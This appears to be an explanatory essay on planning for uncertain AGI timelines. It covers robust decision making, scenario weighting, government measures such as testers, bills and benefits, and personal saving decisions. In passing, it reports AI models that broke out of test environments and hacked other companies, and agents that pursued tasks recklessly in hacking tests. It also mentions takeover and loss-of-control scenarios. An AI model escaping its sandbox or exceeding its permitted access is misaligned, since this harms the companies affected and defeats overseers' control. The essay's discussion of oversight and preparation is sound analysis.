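In *Games Against Nature* (1951), John Milnor compared these rules by the basic principles each satisfies. Planners can reasonably try several rules. If they all lead to the same plan, the choice of rule doesn't matter, and if they lead to different plans, the planners know which number to investigate.

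### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robust decision making turns this kind of check into a method. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis "backward". Analysts normally predict the future and then find the best plan for it. Here they start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. The process has four steps:

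1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, the plans they could choose and the uncertainties that matter.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. The decision-makers either revise the plan and test it again, or decide that preventing the remaining failures would cost too much.

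A water agency in Southern California tried this in 2007. Two years earlier it had adopted a plan that relied on much more groundwater and recycled water but didn't consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, counting it as a failure if costs were at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. It failed in nearly 120. The main danger was a combination of at least 10 percent less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and climate change reducing imported water more than expected.

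The agency then considered checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of water from wet years cut them to 25, and the agency chose this version. Most of the benefit came from the promise to check and respond, which cost little at the start. RAND developed the method and is reporting its own success. Lempert and colleagues add that even customers who doubted climate change accepted the plan. They didn't have to agree on a forecast to see what would make the old plan fail.

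The method can also expose an unexamined assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the answer depended mainly on two, the likelihood of a very large attack and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured victims. Both agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these victims nothing. With almost any other amount, they would have found that the guarantee saved money.

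AI policy contains many assumptions of this kind. A plan might depend on companies obeying their own safety thresholds. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that existing policies don't take failure seriously enough and assume people will stay in control, so it recommends robust decision making. It also recommends that governments and companies agree beforehand on how they will adapt.

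A useful model will be harder to build for AI transitions than for water supply. Engineers know roughly how much water a reservoir loses in a dry year, but nobody has a comparable model of how a treaty or a retraining programme would perform during a takeoff. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful futures, because they can remove an implausible one later but may never notice one they left out. This advice reduces the risk of missing a scenario, but it can't correct a model that gets cause and effect wrong.

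Planners can still work backwards by hand. In the invented example, carrying on has the smaller maximum regret if the hedge scores below 10 in a fast takeoff, so planners would ask what could reduce its score that far. If the cause would be safeguards starting too late, they can begin work on those safeguards now without changing the rest of the plan.

### Hidden probabilities

A plan that fails in only 25 of 200 cases is still unsafe if those 25 are the likeliest, so counting failures may not avoid the need for probabilities. *Tough enough*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), examines whether rules like this are attractive only because people implicitly assume some probabilities.

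How planners divide the future into scenarios can have the same effect. If the government counted each of the four main causes of delayed AGI as a separate scenario, with the same scores as before, it would have seven scenarios. With equal weights, carrying on would then average 67.1 and the hedge 66.4. Carrying on would come out ahead only because delay would get four-sevenths of the weight instead of a quarter. The best-worst-case and regret rules don't have this problem, because repeating a scenario doesn't change a plan's worst score or largest regret.

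Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough plan when they could look for the best one and count robustness as one of its merits. If two plans both score at least 30 in every scenario but one always scores higher, nobody should be indifferent between them. A minimum standard is therefore more useful for rejecting plans than for choosing among those that pass.

The objections matter less if robust decision making is used as a method, not as the definition of a right decision. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, draws this distinction. As a method, robust decision making helped the water agency find and repair a weakness. The agency still had to judge how likely the remaining failures were and how much it would pay to avoid them.

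### Keeping options open

The water agency did better because it decided in advance how it would change its plan. Lempert and colleagues found something similar when they studied how the world economy could grow without ruining the environment. None of the fixed policies they tested was robust. The best strategy they found set environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusted policy each year to meet them. It also included a "safety valve" to keep pollution cuts from becoming too expensive (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005, *Shaping the Future*).

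Korinek suggests introducing a small basic income that a government could increase if wages collapsed. Keeping it small until then would cost relatively little, and the government would already have a working payment system if it needed to raise the payments.

Suppose the government in the invented example starts with the hedge and can switch to the best plan once it recognises the scenario, losing 5 points if it switches. It would score 75 in a slow aligned takeoff, 45 in a fast one, 60 in social disruption, where the hedge is already best, and 85 in a delay. The average rises from 60 to about 66. If a fast takeoff leaves too little time to switch, the average is about 64, so most of the gain from switching remains.

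A false alarm would do much more harm. If the government mistook a delay for a fast takeoff and switched to the bet, it would score 15 instead of 85. If it made this mistake in more than one delay out of seven, its average score in delays would be higher if it never switched. Flexibility is therefore worth little without good evidence about which scenario is under way.

Some choices also can't wait. Lempert and colleagues warn that officials may call a plan adaptive to avoid a hard decision or leave it to their successors. Flexibility can also be a weakness in negotiations. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who clearly can't swerve has an advantage. Similarly, Plan A's threat to destroy data centres would be less believable from a government that kept its options open.

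However, adaptive plans can help people who disagree about the future. Lempert and colleagues give the example of a construction project that will go ahead only if an environmental assessment finds it acceptable. Supporters and opponents can both accept the assessment if each side trusts the other to respect the result. Similarly, officials who disagree about takeoff speed could agree now on what they would do if AI research accelerated fourfold.

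### When one scenario matters most

A robust plan can be mediocre in every scenario. The hedge is the best plan only in social disruption, and in a fast takeoff it scores 15 points lower than the bet. That loss is small if a point is worth the same in every scenario. But if a fast takeoff could decide whether humanity survives, a point in that scenario might be worth far more.

Suppose the government multiplies every score in the fast takeoff column by the same number. With equal probabilities, the bet beats the hedge once that number is above about 7.7. Under the regret rule, the threshold is about 4.7. The hedge always wins under the best-worst-case rule, however large the number, because the bet still scores only 20 in a delay. A planner who thinks survival is at stake has good reason to reject that rule.

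Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. Entrepreneurs who would risk everything for a fortune care mainly about the few futures in which they could make one. But most people who make long-term public policy worry more about avoiding disasters, so they may be attracted to a plan that is only decent in most futures but prevents the worst outcome in one. The method allows them to give survival a much larger score.

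Sarma and colleagues recommend looking first for investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, and stating openly which others depend on a particular date. They are responding to the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. They object that, taken to extremes, this argument would support nearly any amount of precautionary spending, since someone can always point to a small chance of catastrophe.

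That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to spend the rest of the money. The government can at least make the disagreement more precise. Someone who favours the bet has to argue that a fast takeoff is more than 72 percent likely, that its stakes are about eight times as high as those of the other scenarios, or some combination of the two, and colleagues can challenge that claim.

### Weighting scenarios by influence

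High stakes alone aren't a good reason to focus on a scenario, because a planner may be unable to change what happens in it. Suppose the government adds a fifth scenario in which humanity loses control of AI whatever anyone does, and every plan scores 0. Despite the stakes, this scenario gives no reason to prefer one plan to another. Adding it doesn't change the order of the expected values or any of the maximum regrets, but it makes the best-worst-case rule useless, since every plan now has a worst score of 0.

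Many people who work on AI safety therefore weight each scenario by its probability multiplied by how much their actions would matter in it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, calls the second factor "leverage". A table that scores every plan in every scenario already includes leverage, as the differences between plans' scores within each scenario, so weighting the table by leverage would count it twice. Weighting by leverage is most useful to someone who has no such table and needs to decide which scenario to work on.

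People often use this argument to justify focusing on early AGI. Few people are preparing for it, so each one can make more difference, and the risk of losing control of AI is probably higher if AGI comes early. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that the near future is easier to predict and that someone who prepares for early AGI can change plans if it doesn't arrive. Someone who prepares for late AGI may not have time to change plans if it arrives early.

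One good reply is that people and money can grow over time. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, to which many AI safety researchers belong, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years. Another is that some work, such as building a new research field, can't be done in a hurry. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a third in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people can aim their work better when a threat is close, because they understand it better. He made exceptions for work that sets the direction of a field or helps it grow, which is better done early.

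Another consideration is how good the future would be if people kept control. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming no AI takeover, for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each number is the product of four probabilities. For 2027, Taylor sees a 76 percent chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, a 97 percent chance of then avoiding other catastrophes, a 57 percent chance that enough people with good values have influence, and a 50 percent chance that their ideals don't later go wrong. The product is 0.21.

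On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29 to 54 percent more in 2035 than in 2027. Assuming the two dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. If 2027 were twice as likely as 2035, it would be the better focus even if the reductions were equal.

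The estimates are very uncertain. Taylor's estimates for 2027 are nearly five times MacAskill's, and both say they could have ranked the dates in the opposite order on another day. Much of the fall by 2045 comes from their view that China would probably have more influence by then, which others may judge differently. The exercise supports the claim that the case for focusing on early AGI is incomplete more strongly than it supports 2035 as the right date.

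The best date to plan for can also depend on how likely one thinks disaster is. Delaney points out that if disaster is unlikely overall, it will probably happen only if AGI comes unusually early, so someone trying to prevent it should focus on early dates. If disaster is very likely, the main hope may be that AGI comes late, so it could be better to focus on later dates. Delaney leans towards planning for the fairly early date by which a person thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI will have arrived.

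The right weights also depend on who is planning. Forethought suggests that experienced people who can start immediately should focus on preventing a takeover if AGI comes early, while donors should aim closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to use large sums well. Britain has little influence over how AI develops but a great deal over what happens to British workers who lose their jobs, so it could reasonably give social disruption more weight than the United States does, even if the two agreed on the probability of every scenario.

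## What should governments and companies prepare?

Governments and companies can make some preparations now, whichever scenario is coming, but should wait for evidence before making others. The right evidence depends on the policy. A government that waited for job losses before testing whether AI models could help make a biological weapon would act far too late. If it raised benefits whenever a model passed a difficult exam, it might spend money to offset job losses that never happened.

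### Which evidence to act on

Sarma and colleagues match three kinds of policy to three kinds of timing. Security policy should follow what AI systems can demonstrably do. Officials therefore have to test systems before companies release them, which requires early access and staff who can examine the models. They also have to judge whether an ability matters in practice. A model that explains how to grow a virus adds less danger if the hard part is the laboratory work. Sarma and colleagues would plan security for the earliest plausible date, because unneeded tests do much less harm than a missed threat.

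Support for research, specialist training and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of the latest forecast. Research programmes take years to produce results, and a government that stops one can't quickly rehire the people who leave. A research funder that followed the AI Futures Project's forecasts would have cut its budget in 2025 and restored it in 2026.

Governments should provide economic support once they observe effects such as lost jobs and falling wages, but they have to build the means of delivering it before then. Sarma and colleagues concede that this approach assumes disruption will take years. If AI automated a large share of office work at once, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable jobs to train for. They also argue for starting early because voters may turn against AI research if the government has no credible plan for people who lose their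 jobs.

One event can call for more than one response. A model that completes long software projects on its own could help hackers immediately, while programmers might keep their jobs for years. In that case, officials would tighten security at once and start tracking programmers' pay and employment more closely.

### Preparing too little or too much

Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing too little for early AGI would do more harm than preparing too much. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have hired specialists and built testing facilities earlier than necessary, but both will have been useful in the meantime.

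On the other hand, money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones, and badly designed rules could stop defenders from using AI against hackers. The harm from premature rules is also easier to overlook than a disaster that an inquiry can trace to a missing safeguard.

The two arguments mostly apply to different measures. The first is convincing for skills and facilities, which keep much of their value if AGI is late, and the second for restrictions, which can do harm as soon as they start. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour building expertise and testing capacity that would be useful whichever technical approach leads to AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

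Governments that don't prepare enough can also end up overregulating. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks it is unclear how much automated research would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It still supports some preparation, partly because a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans. A government with a narrow, tested way to slow AI research might be less tempted to use a crude one.

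### Economic support for different degrees of disruption

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collects nine kinds of policy, mostly from outside economists and policy experts, and sorts them by how badly AI disrupts work. Anthropic doesn't necessarily endorse them all.

| Degree of disruption | Policies |
|---|---|
| Nearly any | Grants to employers who train workers; tax breaks for training and keeping staff; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for power and data centres |
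| Moderate, with measurable losses of jobs and pay | Assistance for displaced workers; taxes on computing power or AI output |
| Fast, with dramatic job losses | Public funds that own stakes in AI; taxes on consumption; a low tax on business wealth |

Assistance for displaced workers might start at about $700 million a year and be designed to grow with job losses. A five-point rise in unemployment would require far more, because it would put about 8.5 million of the roughly 170 million people in the American labour force out of work. Split among them, $700 million would come to about $82 each.

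How long it takes to introduce a tax depends on the country. Of the 38 OECD members, 37 already have a value-added tax and would only have to change its rate or scope, while the United States would have to create one.

Faster permits are less robust than their place in the top row suggests. Connecting a new power plant to the American grid typically takes four to six years, and a new transmission line can take ten or more, so the extra electricity would arrive too late to matter in a takeoff lasting months. Electricity that arrived before a takeoff could make it faster. In the British Augmented Growth scenario, shortages of computing power help keep progress manageable. Anthropic's groups differ only in what happens to the economy, so they don't capture this problem. Anthropic also has an interest in faster permits because it needs the electricity itself.

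Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) ties policy measures to three levels of American unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak. Some measures, such as upgrading unemployment insurance systems, have to start at the lowest level. Many states use old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency benefit extensions during the pandemic and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Better systems would also help in an ordinary recession.

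Anthropic also proposes investment accounts for every American, which might hold shares in AI companies. These accounts would suit a slow transition much better than a sudden one because they need time to grow. At a 5 percent annual return, $1,000 becomes about $1,100 after two years and $2,650 after twenty.

Unemployment is a late signal of disruption, and the American programme for extending unemployment benefits can itself respond late and unevenly when it rises. Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and the same in every state. A government could pass such a law now and pay almost nothing until unemployment rose.

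Some measures that help in a temporary slump could do harm if the slump is permanent. Wage insurance, for example, tops up the pay of displaced workers who accept a lower-paid job. American research suggests that it gets people back to work and pays for itself, while Canadian and German studies are less encouraging. But if the economy permanently needs far fewer workers, a government may want people's incomes to depend less on having a job, and support tied to employment could make them depend on it more. Anthropic therefore expects to phase out some of the early measures if disruption becomes extreme.

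To compare larger benefits with wage insurance using Anthropic's economic scenarios, a finance ministry would first have to add policy responses and any fall in consumer demand. The model behind the scenarios leaves out both, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

### Three American bills

Frontier AI bills introduced or drafted in Congress show how much lead times matter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check models.

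The SAFE AI Act, whose draft text came out on 2 December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. That would close the loophole that shuts out British testers in *AI 2027*. The act would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require a minimum of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

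The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the government emergency power to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. In that time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months, and 64-fold if it doubled every three. Congress must first pass the bill. The original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028.

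That schedule would suit a slow takeoff or a long delay, since it would give the regulator time to hire staff and companies time to comment on the standards. In a fast takeoff, it could easily be too late. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, companies would probably have fully automated AI research before most of the bill took effect. The bill would also do little about social disruption, because its main measures deal with dangerous models rather than jobs.

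The emergency power is the part best suited to a fast takeoff, but officials would need evidence to use it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the evaluators are among the measures that start after 18 months, the government could have the power to stop a model long before it had anyone inside the company to advise it on when to use that power.

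Starting all preparations sooner wouldn't be enough, because some depend on others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which developers could release a model if government testers missed their deadline. That rule would offer little protection if the agency lacked the staff and tools to finish testing on time. Congress could instead fund hiring and test development immediately and introduce the formal requirements later.

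### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outside assessors could supply some of the missing evidence much sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* explains that in October 2026 the company gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

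Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. They agreed to the deadline on 3 December, which gives them four weeks. But the agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

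Assessors are useful in several scenarios. In a slow takeoff, they can check whether developers have fixed a fault. If AGI is delayed, they can examine the models that people already use. In a fast takeoff, they would already be inside the company and would not have to spend two months getting a security clearance. They would help less with social disruption, although they could check what companies report about replacing workers.

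When access is voluntary, a company can decline to renew it, and an auditor who wants another contract may hesitate to criticise a client. Publication delays also matter more as research speeds up. At the peak speed in *AI 2027*, when research runs 50 times as fast as normal, a two-week delay would cover almost two years of ordinary progress. Agreements should therefore let assessors warn officials immediately, even if the public has to wait for the report.

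To prepare for a fast takeoff, a government would need to do more than test models. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Even with aligned AI, people would face new weapons, governments that use AI to entrench themselves, and AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people can always leave such problems to more capable AI, because some decisions may come before that AI is available or be too hard to reverse. A country could, for example, decide now who may give orders to military AI, since a leader who already commanded an army of robots would have little reason to accept limits.

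### Ordinary companies and public services

Most organisations don't build AI and can't influence a takeoff, but they can avoid plans that depend on a single scenario. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of national AI strategy. Both are just as useful to a hospital or a city council.

Suppose a city's benefits office has 50 caseworkers. It buys an AI system that lets 20 of them do the same work, and cuts the other 30 jobs. If the system fails, the remaining 20 can process only 40 percent of the usual claims. If AI has also put many local people out of work and claims have doubled, they can process only 20 percent of them. The office would be most exposed in the social disruption scenario, because more people would need benefits.

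A second AI provider would reduce this danger if the office regularly ran some claims through it. The office should also check which models its suppliers use, because two software companies may rely on the same one. It could also keep a fallback model on its own computers. That model may be less capable, but nobody can withdraw it or raise its price. The office would still need written procedures and an occasional day of working without AI, so that staff remember how to process claims themselves.

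Governments and companies should separately test their plans against a rise in AI prices. A company that replaced staff costing $5 million with AI costing $500,000 would lose its whole saving if the AI's price rose tenfold, the increase Dwarkesh Patel expects in the cost of computing power. It would be even worse off if its former employees had found other jobs.

Anthropic's 2026 framework advises companies to redesign junior roles around AI and to decide beforehand how they will use the time AI saves, so that they don't cut jobs by default. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if employers are comfortable adopting it, but the advice is sensible. In the Transformation Economy scenario, companies that stop hiring juniors run short of experts later. A company that keeps training a few juniors would waste some money if AI soon replaced experts too, but it would be much better off if AGI were delayed.

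Staffing is also harder for one company to manage alone, because a company that automates slowly may lose customers to one that automates faster. Anthropic would therefore support rules on how quickly companies replace workers through automation if unemployment reached about 10 percent, provided the rules applied to every company.

Security measures help in all four scenarios, because criminals already use AI. An organisation can install updates quickly, keep backups that it has practised restoring, and give its own AI agents access only to the systems they need. Restricting access also limits the damage from an agent that pursues its task recklessly, as Anthropic's models did in hacking tests.

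### The measures compared

The ratings below are judgements about how useful each measure would be if a government or company began it now.

| Measure | Slow aligned takeoff | Fast uncertain takeoff | Social disruption | Delayed AGI | Type | Lead time | Cost if the need doesn't arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff who test models | High | High | Some | High | Robust | A year or more | Salaries, though existing models need testing anyway |
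| Outside assessors in AI companies | High | High | Some | Some | Robust | Weeks to months | Fees and some risk of leaks |
| Steady funding for research and specialists | High | Some | Some | High | Robust | Years | Money that other work could have used |
| Better systems for paying benefits | Some | Some | High | Some | Robust | Years | Low, because ordinary recessions require them too |
| Second AI provider, manual fallback and better security | High | Some | High | High | Robust | Months | A second contract and staff time |
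| Automatic extension of unemployment benefits | Low | Some | High | Low | Contingent | Time to pass a law | Almost nothing until unemployment rises |
| Investment accounts for everyone | High | Low | Some | Some | Contingent | Decades | Public money, which account holders keep |
| New taxes to replace lost income tax | Some | Some | High | Low | Contingent | Years without a value-added tax, less with one | Administration and distorted investment |
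| Faster permits for power and data centres | Some | Low | Low | High if electricity is short | Contingent | 4 to 10 years or more | Possibly a faster takeoff or faster job losses |
| Emergency power to halt a model | Some | High | Low | Low | Contingent | Time to pass a law | Low unless officials use it wrongly |
| Power to limit the growth of capabilities | Some | High | Some | Low | Contingent | Time to pass a law, then up to 18 months | Lost benefits if officials use it needlessly |

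Several of the contingent measures, such as the emergency power, still have to be in place before anyone needs them.

### Have AI scenarios changed any plans?

Documented cases of a department or company changing a plan because of AI scenarios are hard to find. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies and others, but that isn't evidence that anyone later moved money or staff. Brookings, a research organisation, calls Anthropic the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework built around scenarios. The framework mainly recommends what governments should do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, though scenarios may not have led to that decision.

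None of these is comparable to the Californian water agency's change of plan. Some comparable cases may be secret, since governments rarely publish contingency plans and companies rarely explain why they changed their plans.

Actual incidents seem to have influenced legislators more visibly than scenarios have. When Jacobs and the other sponsors presented the SAFE AI Act, they pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Scenarios may still help officials prepare detailed measures to propose when an incident makes politicians willing to act.

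Governments could also make it easier to find out whether scenarios change their plans. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* proposes that the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report" from a respected lead author and a small team of experts. The Commission could ask each of its departments to test one existing plan against the report's scenarios and publish any resulting changes.

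## What should an individual prepare?

A government can pay for retraining, safety tests and unemployment insurance all at once, but a person has one career, usually one home, and almost no influence over which scenario happens. Some personal choices are also hard or impossible to undo, such as having children or waiting until it is too late to have them.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks people should plan for the futures in which their choices make a difference, unless they are something like 99 percent sure that nothing they do matters. He makes this argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, in response to people who conclude that planning is pointless because AI will either kill everyone or make everyone rich.

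Writers disagree about the futures in which personal choices matter most. In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman (2024) thinks they matter most if AI turns out to be only about as transformative as the internet, so he still saves for retirement and raises children much as before. Todd pays more attention to futures in which AGI arrives and money still matters. Kaufman therefore plans mainly for delayed AGI, while Todd also plans for a slow takeoff and social disruption.

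Most of the published advice is opinion. It comes largely from bloggers and people who work on AI safety, and nobody has tracked how those who followed it fared. The entries in this table are also judgements. They are not financial advice, which would have to consider a particular person's debts, dependants and tax rules.

| Choice | Slow aligned takeoff | Fast uncertain takeoff | Social disruption | Delayed AGI |
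|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep saving for retirement | Helps if wages fall before governments share the wealth | Worthless in a catastrophe, perhaps very valuable otherwise | Replaces lost wages | Pays for retirement |
| Borrow heavily at a fixed rate | May pay off if interest rates rise | Little time to benefit | Dangerous if the borrower's pay falls | The borrower repays as usual |
| Build skills that AI lacks | Valuable for years | Valuable for months | Protects against some layoffs | Valuable for decades |
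| Move to the countryside | Little effect | Safer in a pandemic or war | Fewer jobs nearby | Mostly a matter of taste |
| Keep emergency supplies | Seldom needed | Useful in disasters people can survive | Useful in cyberattacks and unrest | Cheap insurance |
| Postpone having children | Better fertility medicine may arrive in time | The outcome may become clearer | Avoids extra costs during a layoff | May be too late |
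| Look after health and relationships | More years to enjoy | Support in a crisis | Support after losing a job | The usual benefits |

### The argument against saving

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has paid nothing into a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for about ten years. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). Elon Musk has reached a similar conclusion from the opposite expectation. A commentary in TribLive reports Musk's prediction that in a decade or two AI will create such abundance that people won't need to save for retirement. The two views combine into one argument:

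1. AGI will arrive before today's workers retire.
2. It will bring either catastrophe or abundance.
3. Savings are useless in a catastrophe and unnecessary in abundance.
4. People should therefore spend the money now.

The first premise leaves out delayed AGI. The premise is fairly plausible for a 30-year-old, who won't retire until the 2060s, but much less plausible for a 58-year-old.

The second leaves out social disruption, in which wages collapse and the gains go to shareholders, and the early years of a slow takeoff, when people could lose their jobs long before anyone pays them a dividend. The third is doubtful because some things would stay scarce even in a very rich world. Todd's examples are land and, at least at first, life-extending treatments.

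In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), John-Clark Levin defends a milder version. He advises people to take the family trip to Italy now, and thinks anyone in their 30s or younger will usually get more from a dollar spent today than from one spent after 2050. He still recommends emergency savings and warns against running up credit card debt. But the advice depends on the second premise, that the future will probably go either very well or very badly.

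### The argument for saving more

The opposite view starts from the same technology. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI lets owners replace paid workers with data centres and software, so capital can do more and more of what only labour could do before. A full case for saving more needs four premises:

1. Wages eventually collapse.
2. Returns on investment rise, because everyone needs more chips, robots and factories.
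3. Savers keep their property through the transition.
4. Governments don't share the new wealth widely enough to make private savings unnecessary.

Todd thinks money saved now could grow a hundredfold or more. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an extreme scenario in which AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice. Everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate, so people who were poor before the transition stay relatively poor.

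If AGI is delayed, the first two premises may fail, but people will still need pensions. Putting everything into AI shares is then dangerous because they could crash. Kaufman thinks markets probably underestimate AI but hasn't acted on this, because it is hard to work out which companies will win.

The third premise could easily fail in a fast takeoff. An AI or a small group that had seized control of the economy would have little reason to respect anyone's pension fund. Todd also doubts the fourth, at least in democracies, because voters whose wages were falling would demand a share of AI profits.

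Levin adds that most readers don't have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives. One commenter replied that some savings are still better than none, especially in countries with no big AI companies to tax. That seems right, and it suggests savings are more useful for getting through a bad decade than for becoming permanently rich.

### How much saving to give up

Saving too little is a much worse mistake than saving too much. Todd points out that spending 20 percent more for five years might buy an extra holiday or so, while someone who spends everything will have no pension if AGI arrives late.

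A break from saving can also do lasting damage. Suppose a 35-year-old saves $6,000 a year until 65 and earns 5 percent a year after inflation. The savings grow to about $399,000. If they save nothing for the first ten years, the total is about $198,000. Skipping a third of the payments cuts the total by about half because the early payments have the longest time to grow.

Todd discusses a standard economic model of how much to save, in which even a large allowance for the chance that money becomes useless raises recommended spending by only 1 or 2 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) similarly recommends saving most, but not all, of the normal amount. Mowshowitz considers a catastrophe very likely if AGI comes soon, so this advice doesn't depend on optimism.

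A cruder rule is to multiply normal savings by the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by retirement. Someone who put that chance at 40 percent would save 40 percent of the usual amount. This makes sense only if savings are worthless in every future with transformative AI, so it leaves out futures in which wages fall but money still buys food. As proposed, the rule doesn't apply to people who expect AI to take their jobs soon.

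Even people who expect catastrophe have some reason to save. In November, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on an online forum where many people expect superintelligence soon. The first two replies opposed stopping, and one pointed out that someone with an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent. There is a precedent for not saving, though. According to Mowshowitz, RAND employees who planned for nuclear war famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them.

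Someone worried about losing a job in 2028 might want to keep some savings outside a retirement account. Mowshowitz notes that Americans can empty such an account in about a week if they pay income tax and a 10 percent penalty, and that it doesn't take many years for the tax advantages to outweigh the penalty. With a 7 percent return, and a 25 percent tax on both income and each year's investment gains, it takes about nine years.

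### What surveys show

There is little sign that many people have stopped saving because of AGI. The best evidence comes from *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026), which uses a national survey of American workers from December 2024 and December 2025. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 to 21 percent. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect this than other workers, after controlling for income, age and many other factors.

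This is surprising because economists generally expect people who fear losing income to save more. But many of these workers may have had less to save. Among those who could afford less in 2025 than in 2024, 35 percent expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11 percent of everyone else. The survey also measured only what people expected to do, and it had no question about whether they thought AI would make saving pointless.

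Ordinary money problems probably explain much more. BenefitsPRO's *Americans prioritizing health care costs over retirement* (2026) reports that 51 percent of survey respondents had stopped or reduced their retirement saving in the previous six months because of the economy.

### Debt and housing

Mowshowitz advises against borrowing as much as possible on the assumption that the world will end in 2030 and the debt will never be repaid, though he makes an exception for mortgages. A borrower who intends to repay a loan due in 2033 has to start preparing now, so the loan doesn't let them spend much more. If they don't intend to repay it, they will be in serious trouble if 2033 arrives as usual.

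Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, is more favourable to long-term fixed-rate debt. If an AI boom pushes up interest rates, people who borrowed earlier keep paying the old rate. The disagreement is fairly small, since a fixed-rate mortgage is the main such loan most people can get.

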